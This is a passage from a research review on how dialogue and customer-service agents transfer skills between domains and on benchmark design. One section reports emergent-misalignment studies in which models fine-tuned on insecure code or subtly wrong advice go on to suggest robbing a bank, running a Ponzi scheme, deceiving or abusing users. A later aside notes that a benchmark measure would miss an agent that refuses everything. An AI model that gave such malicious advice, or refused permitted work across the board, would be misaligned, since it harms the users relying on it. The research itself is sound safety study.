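The gain on τ² retail was 7.4 points, about two thirds of the gain in the original shop. The two shops have different tools and rules, but both involve orders, products and returns. The Toolathlon result is stronger evidence of broad transfer, because the benchmark's 108 tasks cover 32 software applications and include marking students' work and managing servers. The trained model solved 17.6% of these tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3% before training. It also took more turns per task, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration.

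They think the training transferred well because the simulated shop was realistic and its tasks were varied. They did not train the model in a simpler shop for comparison, so reinforcement learning on any large set of tool-using tasks might have worked as well. They also report no telecom or banking scores, which would have shown whether the gains extend to customer service with a different structure.

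An April 2026 experiment seems to show even better transfer between domains. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on airline tasks, after which it scored 77.4% on retail and 32.0% on telecom. They describe the retail result as zero-shot, but their table lists retail as a training domain.

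Modecrua and colleagues give no retail or telecom scores for the model before training, so the results don't establish whether training in one domain helped in another. Training raised the airline score by only 2.9 points, from 63.8% to 66.7%, and the model may already have been good at retail. The airline gain is also uncertain because the training and test tasks may overlap. The team trained the model on τ-bench and tested it on τ²-bench, and they state that the tasks don't overlap, but both benchmarks have 50 airline tasks and the second appears to be a revision of the first.

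### The strongest models in 2026

General-purpose models have improved quickly on three of the four domains. The table compares early scores from the benchmarks' developers with later ones for τ² and banking:

| Domain | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026) |
| Airline | 56% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 76.5% (LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, August 2026) |
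| Telecom | 34% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, 2026) | 24.8% (Claude Sonnet 5, July 2026) |

The later scores for the first three domains are the highest listed in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline* and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. Claude Sonnet 5 got the banking score without memory, using keyword search and a medium level of reasoning. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best scores are probably higher now.

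Telecom went from the hardest of the three τ² domains to the easiest in about a year, perhaps partly because its simulated customers were more reliable. Barres and colleagues found that the customer simulator made mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 6% of telecom conversations, compared with 12% in retail and 13% in airline. An excellent agent would therefore have had a better chance of a near-perfect score in telecom.

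Developers may have trained the newer models on similar troubleshooting tasks, since the benchmark has been public since June 2025, so the improvement does not show that the models transferred skills from other domains to telecom. The smaller experiments are better evidence about transfer because their training domains are known. In them, agents trained on airline and retail could learn to guide a telecom customer, but they made almost no progress in banking, where they also had to find and combine the rules.

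## What does narrow fine-tuning change outside its own domain?

The BERT models of 2021 could not rank replies in any domain before fine-tuning, so any ability they showed on a new corpus was a gain. Large language models can already discuss most subjects before fine-tuning, so narrow training can make them worse outside the training domain or introduce unwanted behaviour that spreads to other subjects. To detect either effect, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, as well as with a model trained on the target domain.

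### From fashion to furniture

Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle (2026), in *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems*, made the first comparison for shopping conversations. They used the SIMMC 2.1 dataset, which has about 7,200 dialogues about fashion and 4,000 about furniture. When a shopper writes "How much is the white dress?", the model has to work out which item in the shop they mean. It receives the conversation and a written description of every item, and returns the matching item's number, or nothing if the shopper has not referred to an item.

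The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, on one domain and tested them on both. They also tested few-shot versions, which had no such training and saw only three worked examples from the source domain in their instructions. BART, an older and much smaller model, provided a comparison. The table gives F1 scores:

| Model | Fashion to fashion | Fashion to furniture | Furniture to furniture | Furniture to fashion |
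|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 70.9 | 6.4 | 78.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5, few-shot | 39.9 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5, few-shot with reasoning | 52.6 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 56.0 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.3, few-shot | 52.1 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.3, few-shot with reasoning | 60.0 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 75.5 | 64.6 | 59.7 |

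BART did well in the domain it was trained on but barely better than random guessing (a score of about 5) in the other. Fine-tuning the larger models on one domain improved their scores on the other, even compared with few-shot models that reasoned step by step. Llama's transfer ratio was 0.81 from furniture to fashion and 1.17 from fashion to furniture, so training on fashion prepared it better for furniture than training on furniture did. The fashion data has more dialogues and more items per scene (over 30 on average, compared with just over 10 for furniture), so it provides more practice on harder cases.

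However, the two domains have the same task, format and labelling rules. The few-shot models tended to list too many items, and fine-tuning on either domain could correct that. The study also measured only this skill, so it can't show whether the models got worse at anything else.

### Agents that lost ability elsewhere

Two other 2026 studies tested for losses more directly by training agents in text-based environments such as shopping sites, puzzles and simulated households. Although these agents mainly issue commands and read the results instead of talking to a user, they act over many turns and learn by reinforcement learning, the method that helped customer-service agents in telecom but barely in banking.

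In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it on the others. The untrained model almost always failed in two of the environments, so the experiment could not have measured a loss of ability there. The team therefore prepared two starting models. One had a short period of reinforcement learning on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The other had a supervised warm-up, learning to imitate recorded attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks), but not from Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle).

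The table shows success rates in percent for the model with the warm-up:

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each model improved by 20 to 61 points in its own environment, and all 12 scores in other environments fell. The average drop was 4.4 points, or about a fifth of the starting score.

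Training on ALFWorld caused the largest average loss, 6.7 points, and training on SciWorld caused the smallest, 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other abilities better when the environment gives the agent more to read and requires longer plans. ALFWorld's descriptions average about 1,600 characters, while those in the other three environments average between 2,900 and 3,100. Realism did not seem to matter much, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle caused a smaller loss than training on ALFWorld, a household simulation.

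Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the team tested part of it experimentally. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training attempts, without changing the task. Across both starting models, this raised 11 of 15 scores in other environments and lowered three. For example, after training on WebShop, the warmed-up model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld with the added details and 17.0% without them. That 25.8% was the only one of the 15 scores to end up above its starting level, so the added details mostly reduced losses rather than producing gains.

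Step-by-step reasoning also seemed to help. A warmed-up model trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5% on WebShop when it reasoned before each action, but 1.0% when it did not. Reasoning made much less difference in the training environment, where one model scored slightly higher without it (77% compared with 73%). But the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, and the comparison has no starting score without reasoning, so it can't show how much of the drop came from training. On Sokoban, some models did better without reasoning.

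### The cost of a warm-up

The supervised warm-up protected the skills it covered, but seemed to make the one skill it left out easier to lose. After training on Sokoban, the model without a warm-up fell from 34.4% to 15.0% on WebShop, while the warmed-up model fell from 38.3% to 34.0%.

Sokoban showed the opposite pattern. After training on WebShop, the model without a warm-up went from 12.5% to 12.8% on Sokoban, but the warmed-up model fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The warm-up had not lowered the Sokoban score, so a test right after it would not have detected this drop. This evidence comes from only one environment that the warm-up didn't cover, and all the scores there were low. Still, a company that warms up a model on a few kinds of conversation would have reason to test other kinds again after later training.

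### A study that found small gains

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in each of five environments: WebShop and ALFWorld again, a search task (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI).

On average, training raised scores in unseen environments by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with about 51 and 41 points in the training environments. The largest gain in an unseen environment was on WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.6 to 47.1. That is about a third of the gain from training on WebShop itself, which raised the score to 86.5. In the researchers' example of how the search practice helped, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into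 the search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details.

Some losses don't show in the averages. In unseen environments, 12 of the 40 scores fell, and the worst drop was on WebShop, where the larger model trained on BabyAI went from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which the model came to depend on. But the smaller model also trained with this list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

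The two studies' results conflict even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld lowered WebShop performance in both models Liu and colleagues tested, but raised it in both models Xi and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues started with models that had only recently learned to use WebShop, and a new skill may be easier to lose. The teams also used different base models and training settings. Whether narrow training harms other abilities therefore seems to depend on the model's earlier training as well as on the two domains.

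Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment and then another, and found that the second stage mostly did not erase what they had learned in the first. Training a WebShop model on TextCraft lowered its WebShop score only from 86.5 to 86.3, and its TextCraft score of 82.5 was slightly higher than the 80.9 of a model trained only on TextCraft. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them together, although ALFWorld and SearchQA scores fell more noticeably along the way.

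A model can retain the skills it was trained on and still lose others. When a model trained on TextCraft was trained further on BabyAI, its score on WebShop, which was in neither training stage, fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Besides reducing skill, narrow training can change how a model behaves on subjects its training data never mentioned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to coding. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

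Advice data can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested GPT-4o as follows:

1. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance.
2. For each question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers.
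4. They gave each copy 44 prompts on other matters, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. A second model judged whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a person checking the data would be less likely to notice the subtle errors.

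Other teams have measured the effect in open models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of financial data containing advice such as putting emergency savings into volatile investments. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong car, career or education advice. The rate for medical advice was much lower in Li, Dai and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), where a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. These studies used different models and not all the same questions, so the figures don't show that financial advice causes more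 misalignment than medical advice.

### Why does the behaviour spread?

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character the model learned in its original training. The original training text includes many malicious or sarcastic characters, who do more than give bad advice. Making such a character more prominent helps the model reproduce the bad advice in the fine-tuning data, but also brings out the character's other behaviour.

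To test this, the team broke the model's internal activity into separate patterns and looked for those that grew after fine-tuning. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking a small group of such patterns during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In the same paper, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. Varied training data, which usually helps useful skills transfer, may therefore also help bad behaviour transfer.

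Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a general evil character, because the harm depends on how close a question is to the training data. They measured this distance inside the model before fine-tuning:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents question x inside the model, μ is the average of these lists over the training questions, and cos measures how closely h(x) and μ point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern consistently.

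The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported each model's best-performing layer. For the advice datasets, nearby questions also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. But a separate experiment also suggests that the data matters. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, changed the rate of misalignment substantially, and the rate was about half as high on average for the code versions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards.

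The two explanations may be compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character that is most active on questions resembling the training data. Bad behaviour would then spread unevenly, and a test on subjects far from the training data could miss much of it.

### When the effect is weak

Mixing in other data can reduce the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad medical, financial or sports advice. Only one, trained on financial advice, became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. However, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when only a quarter of the health answers in its training data were wrong, so diluting bad data is not a reliable safeguard.

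The effect may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code or good health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is a reason for caution about such results, because the apparently very fast recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

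Most of the advice data was also artificial, with a wrong answer to every question. Real support forums contain mistakes, but most helpers there try to answer correctly. These experiments therefore don't show that training on ordinary forum conversations would make a model malicious.

### Why a test of skill would miss it

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured skill and behaviour separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse and dangerous advice. They removed test questions from the same domain as the training data, so that giving bad medical advice would not count against a model trained on it.

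For each behaviour, they calculated how far the rate had risen towards its maximum:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave abusive answers 10% of the time before fine-tuning and 37% afterwards, Δ would be 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30. The table averages Δ over the behaviours and datasets. It averages the change in skill over three tests, which cover science questions, arithmetic and following instructions.

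| Model | Change in skill (points) | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.001 |

Three of the models became slightly more skilled on average while their behaviour got clearly worse. Someone who looked only at the skill scores would conclude that fine-tuning had not harmed Qwen3-8B. Ministral's loss of skill could explain part of its result, since less capable models make more false statements, but lost skill is a poor explanation for abusive answers from models whose skill barely changed.

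The two newest models changed the least. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B because most of its layers have an unusual design. The two models' resistance may therefore not come from better safety training.

Common dialogue measures such as R10@1 and joint goal accuracy also test skill, so a model could record every detail of a hotel booking correctly and still give dangerous advice when the guest asks about something else. A short test of behaviour can miss problems too. Models trained on wrong mathematics answers gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers most often use, but their average Δ for deception was 0.31.

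## When does a benchmark score show transfer between domains?

Even a benchmark that measures the right skill can mislead readers about transfer. A low score on a new domain might mean the test is hard for every model, and a high score might mean the model had already trained on similar conversations. Good test design can rule out many such explanations.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model trained on technical support can also advise travellers. A convincing test would have:

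- Controlled training data: the researchers know what the model trained on, at least in the stage they are studying. For a general-purpose language model this usually means fine-tuning, because few developers disclose all their pre-training data.
- A held-out target: the researchers use no travel conversations to train the model, adjust its settings or choose between versions of it.
- A model trained on the target, which the transfer ratio requires.
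- A simple baseline, such as keyword search or the empty record that nearly matched TRADE on taxi bookings.
- Several source-target pairs: a result for support and travel may not hold for support and cooking, or for travel and support.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. It applies to models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a message asks a question. In simplified form:

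ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the error rate of model h on the target domain.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source domain, which an ordinary in-domain test measures.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. Any two models of the same type will disagree on some share of source messages and some share of target messages. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair of models can produce.
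- λ is the error of the best shared model, meaning the one with the lowest source error and target error added together.

Suppose a support model gets 5% of support messages wrong. The two models whose disagreement rate differs most between the domains disagree on 10% of support messages and 30% of travel messages, so half the divergence is 0.20. The best shared model gets 2% of support messages and 3% of travel messages wrong, so λ is 0.05. The support model's error on travel is then at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30, and it could be much lower.

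The proof compares h with the best shared model. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Their disagreement on the target can be larger by at most half the divergence. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with the shared model or where the shared model is also wrong, so adding the shared model's target error gives the bound.

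If λ is large, no single model of that type does well in both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good target model. This can happen when two corpora give similar messages different labels. *UDALM* (2021) notes that researchers usually assume λ is small and ignore it. That assumption was reasonable for the product reviews that Ben-David and colleagues studied, because words of praise mean much the same for books and saucepans. It is riskier for dialogue datasets with different labelling rules, such as SGD and MultiWOZ. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring λ usually requires some labelled target data, which researchers often lack.

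### Why counting domains does not measure distance

The number of training domains does not appear in the bound. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a version for several sources, which depends on the divergence between the target and the mixture of sources. Adding ten computing forums to a technical corpus would increase the number of domains but might bring the mixture no closer to travel, while one hotel forum could bring it much closer. This fits the earlier result that MANtIS, with 14 sites, was worse preparation for Ubuntu chat than MSDialog.

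Researchers can estimate the distance without any labels by training a classifier to tell source messages from target messages. With equal numbers of each, and an error rate of e, the estimate is:

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate e of 0.5, so the distance is 0. One that is wrong 10% of the time gives a distance of 1.6. The measured distance tends to be an underestimate, because the bound uses a stricter divergence and a better classifier might exist.

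Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, training models to recognise positive reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods and testing them on clothing reviews. Models trained on more distant sources had higher error, so the estimate was useful for comparing sources. But it was much too loose to predict the error, since the distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs.

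The problem could be worse for dialogue. A classifier could probably separate forum posts from live chat almost perfectly by their length, which would put half the divergence near 1. The bound would then guarantee only that the error is at most 100%, even if length made no difference to the task. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence can be hard to estimate because it is a maximum over many possible models. The paper also describes the bound as practical only when each input has one fixed label, but a conversation can have several good replies.

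### Changing the wrong replies can look like changing the domain

In response ranking, the model's input is a conversation paired with a candidate reply. A new way of choosing the wrong replies therefore changes the input distribution and formally creates a new domain, even if the conversations stay the same.

Penha and Hauff measured this effect in their 2021 experiment. They trained each model with wrong replies from a keyword search, then tested it on the same corpus with wrong replies from three methods. The third method used a neural network to find replies close in meaning to the conversation. The table gives R10@1:

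| Corpus | Keyword search, as in training | Random | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 0.615 | 0.263 | 0.310 |
| MSDialog | 0.652 | 0.298 | 0.239 |
| Ubuntu chat | 0.834 | 0.318 | 0.182 |

Switching to random replies lowered the Ubuntu model's score by 0.516, almost as much as the 0.528 drop from moving it to MSDialog. If a researcher had changed both the corpus and the method of choosing replies, the change of method alone could have accounted for most of the drop.

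Random replies were surprisingly hard to reject, since most should be off topic. One likely explanation is that the wrong replies in training were picked by keyword search, so they shared many words with the conversation. A model could learn to treat shared words as a sign that a reply is wrong, and would then tend to pick off-topic replies.

The cross-corpus scores from 2021 don't have this problem, because Penha and Hauff used keyword search to choose the wrong replies for all of them. Researchers can also repeat the comparison with a second method of choosing wrong replies. If the source-trained model trails the target-trained one with both methods, the domain becomes a much better explanation for the gap.

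### The number of candidates

*Challenges in the Evaluation of Conversational Search Systems* (Penha and Hauff, 2020) reviewed 13 ranking benchmarks. Seven gave the model only 10 or 11 candidate replies, and only one gave it more than 100, whereas a working system might have to search millions. In 12 of the benchmarks, the candidates always included the right reply, but a working system might sometimes have no suitable reply to choose from.

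Scores are much lower when a model has to find the true reply in a longer list of candidates. The review reports the best results on MANtIS as 0.733 with 11 candidates and 0.519 with 51. These scores are mean average precision, which here means the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true reply, so a true reply ranked second counts as 0.5. In another competition, the best score on a similar measure was 0.822 with 100 candidates and 0.253 with 120,000.

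Part of the fall on MANtIS comes from the longer list itself, because random guessing would score about 0.27 with 11 candidates and 0.09 with 51. If we rescale the scores so that guessing is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, they become 0.63 and 0.47, which is still a clear drop. But Penha and colleagues took the 10 wrong replies from the same site as the conversation, and the 50 from any of the 14 sites, so some of the change may come from the kind of reply on the list. To isolate the effect of length, they would have to draw both sets of wrong replies from the same pool.

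Short lists of easy candidates can also hide a transfer problem, because a model trained on another domain can score almost as well as one trained on the test domain. Suppose a support model scores 0.90 and a travel model scores 0.95 on a travel test with ten easy candidates, a transfer ratio of about 0.95. When they search the full collection, they might score 0.20 and 0.40, a ratio of 0.5.

### When a good reply counts as wrong

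Only the recorded reply counts as correct, and it can be an odd one. In Penha and Hauff's 2023 retrieval study, an Ubuntu user asked when a version called Dapper would come out, and the reply marked correct was "just kidding couple hours". A model that chose a message warning of a possible delay would get no credit, although that message is a reasonable answer.

A benchmark that counts only the recorded forum reply as correct may penalise a model trained on another domain more than one trained on the target domain. Both might find a helpful reply, but the target-trained model has also learned how people on that forum usually write, which could help it pick the recorded one. Part of the apparent transfer gap would then be a difference in style.

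Replies also rarely repeat earlier ones word for word. In the 2020 review, fewer than 11% of Ubuntu replies and 2% of MSDialog replies did so, and many of those were only thanks. A benchmark that includes the true reply in every candidate list therefore gives the model a reply that a system limited to past conversations would often lack.

Penha and Hauff suggest adding paraphrases of the true reply to the list of correct answers, or giving credit to replies that closely resemble it. For a transfer test, people could also judge each model's top reply without knowing which model chose it, which would take far less work than judging every candidate.

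### Contamination

Contamination means that test material, or a near copy of it, was in the model's training data. The overlap between MANtIS and the earlier retrieval model's Stack Exchange data was discovered because the model's developers had listed its training data.

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test, then for close paraphrases. Searching for exact matches takes little computation but misses edited copies. If researchers find overlap, they can recalculate the score without the affected questions or retrain the model without the suspect source.

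Without access, they have to rely on indirect signs:

- They can give the model the first half of a test conversation and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word.
- They can reword the questions and see whether the score falls.
- They can compare its scores on conversations from before and after its training data ends.

Each of these signs of contamination can be misleading. A model may score lower on reworded questions because they are harder to understand, as some of the reworded schemas in SGD-X may have been, or on recent conversations because they concern products it has never come across. A model can also benefit from having trained on an answer without being able to recite it, so these checks can reveal contamination, but a clean result doesn't rule it out.

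Private tests avoid much of the problem. The organisers keep the conversations secret, run the models themselves and limit how often each developer can submit, since repeated scores would help developers tune their models to the test. Newly written conversations also work, but only until they appear in later models' training data.

A new conversation isn't necessarily from a new domain, as with the banking questions in MTRAG-UN. Keeping a test private can rule out memorised answers, but the model may still have trained on the same subject. To show transfer between domains, researchers therefore need to control some stage of training. Invented services with made-up rules are closer to an unfamiliar domain, although they usually borrow a lot from real services.

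### What 50 tasks can show

Customer-service benchmarks are often small, and τ-bench has only 50 airline tasks. If an agent succeeds at a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent that solves 40% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.136, or about 14 percentage points. Its success rate over a larger set of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. With 115 tasks, as in retail, the margin would be 9 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 tasks.

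A transfer ratio has an even wider margin of error because both of its scores are uncertain. If the source-trained agent solves 40% of 50 tasks and the target-trained agent solves 50%, the ratio is 0.8. Treating the two results as independent gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.2, which is consistent with anything from a serious failure to transfer to no failure at all.

Comparing the agents task by task usually gives a more precise answer, because both face the same easy and hard cases. In the telecom experiment described earlier, one agent solved 73 tasks that the other failed, and the reverse happened seven times. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. By contrast, the 2.9-point airline gain reported in April 2026 amounts to one or two tasks out of 50.

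Running each task several times reduces the variation caused by the agent and the simulated customer. It does not make up for having few tasks, because the same 50 situations may still be unusually easy or hard. Testing more tasks in one domain gives a better estimate for that domain but does not measure performance in others. Support for a general claim about transfer also depends on the number of source-target pairs tested.

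### Do simulated users behave like people?

Ranking benchmarks also test each turn separately, with the real conversation up to that point as input, which is another weakness Penha and Hauff point out in their 2020 review. If a technical support model asks a traveller about their router, the input for the next turn contains the human adviser's reply instead. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes, which are probably more common in an unfamiliar domain.

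Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench solve this by having a user simulator respond to whatever the agent writes, but the score then depends on how realistic the simulator is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with the same agent and 31 different simulators.

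The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the large group of general-purpose simulators overestimated this rate. The highest estimate was 77.8%, so the typical overestimate was smaller than 14 points. Four models trained to imitate people or play characters underestimated the rate, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

Simulated customers were easier to deal with than human ones. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers early, and they complained less when something went wrong.

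Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, agent success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Its component scores varied widely, with 87.6 for reactions to errors but only 45.1 for communication style. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test, telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its index score from 70.9 to 64.6.

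The study also compared the automatic scores with people's judgements. People judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may be wrong in these cases. A customer may be pleased with a refund that breaks the company's rules, or may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. The two measures clearly capture different things, so a benchmark should report them separately.

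One concern about transfer is that an agent might adapt to the simulator as well as to the task. The agents trained on airline and retail conversations learned from simulated customers, and researchers also used simulated customers to test them in telecom. Their skill at guiding a polite, cooperative customer carried over to a new domain, but it might carry over less well to an impatient person. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. They used a single agent, and their participants were mostly English speakers in the United States playing a role.

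Testing with a different simulator from the one used in training is a partial remedy. Zhou and colleagues go further and recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers can then report whether the agents keep the same ranking. They should use separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to check it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes several newer checks, including whether simulated users reproduce the pattern of successes and failures in real conversations.

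### Testing the benchmark itself

A domain can also look easy because its tasks avoid the difficult rules. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, proposed ways to measure this without running any agents. A language model reads each task and judges whether the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and the company's policy. It also lists the rules that the customer's request would break, such as asking to remove a passenger when the airline doesn't allow it. Coverage is then:

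coverage = rules that at least three tasks challenge / all rules

When Koren and colleagues applied this measure to the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, coverage was 0.31 with one judge and 0.46 with another. They conclude that a substantial share of the rules are not challenged by any task, but the measure doesn't quite establish this, because a rule challenged by only one or two tasks also counts as uncovered. Coverage is low partly because there are few tasks. The judges found an average of 0.38 and 0.60 broken rules per task, or 19 and 30 in total, which is enough to challenge at most six or ten rules three times each.

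If the tasks in a new domain rarely involve its special rules, an agent could pass most of them with general politeness and competent tool use. Its score would show that those general skills transfer, but not that it can follow the new domain's rules.

Koren and colleagues checked their measures by generating benchmarks with five language models of different strength. Benchmarks from stronger models nearly always scored better, and scores fell when the researchers deliberately mismatched tasks and expected behaviour. One person also rated 50 tasks, and those ratings correlated with the judges' scores at 0.32 to 0.67. This is encouraging, but ratings from a single annotator are limited evidence that the measures are valid, and a stronger model doesn't always write a better test.

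τ³-bench scored poorly on consistency, with averages between 3.5 and 5.3 out of 10, partly because its answer key usually records only the final outcome. The judge deducts points for missing steps, so it can mark down a short answer key that is correct. The coverage measure counts only requests that break a rule, so it ignores tests that would catch an agent that refuses everything.

### The case for imperfect benchmarks

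Measuring transfer between all 14 MANtIS sites would take 196 tests, because a model trained on each site would have to be tested on every site. With 50 human conversations per test, that would be 9,800 conversations, and researchers would have to collect them again for each new kind of model. Penha and Hauff accept that tests with live users are more reliable, but note that they are expensive, slow and impossible to repeat exactly. Building realistic tasks by hand is also expensive, because someone has to design the scenarios, simulate the company's tools and database, and specify what the agent should do.

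Some flaws also matter less in a comparison than in a single score. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible because of mistakes in the answer key. Two agents that would otherwise score 0.40 and 0.50 would then score about 0.36 and 0.45, and the transfer ratio would still be 0.8. The ratio stays the same only if the flaw affects both agents alike. It can change when one system can exploit a shortcut, such as the empty passage lists in the SemEval contest.

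A fixed public benchmark also lets other researchers check a surprising result. Ye and colleagues could retest the apparently perfect transfer from MANtIS to MSDialog because both corpora were public.
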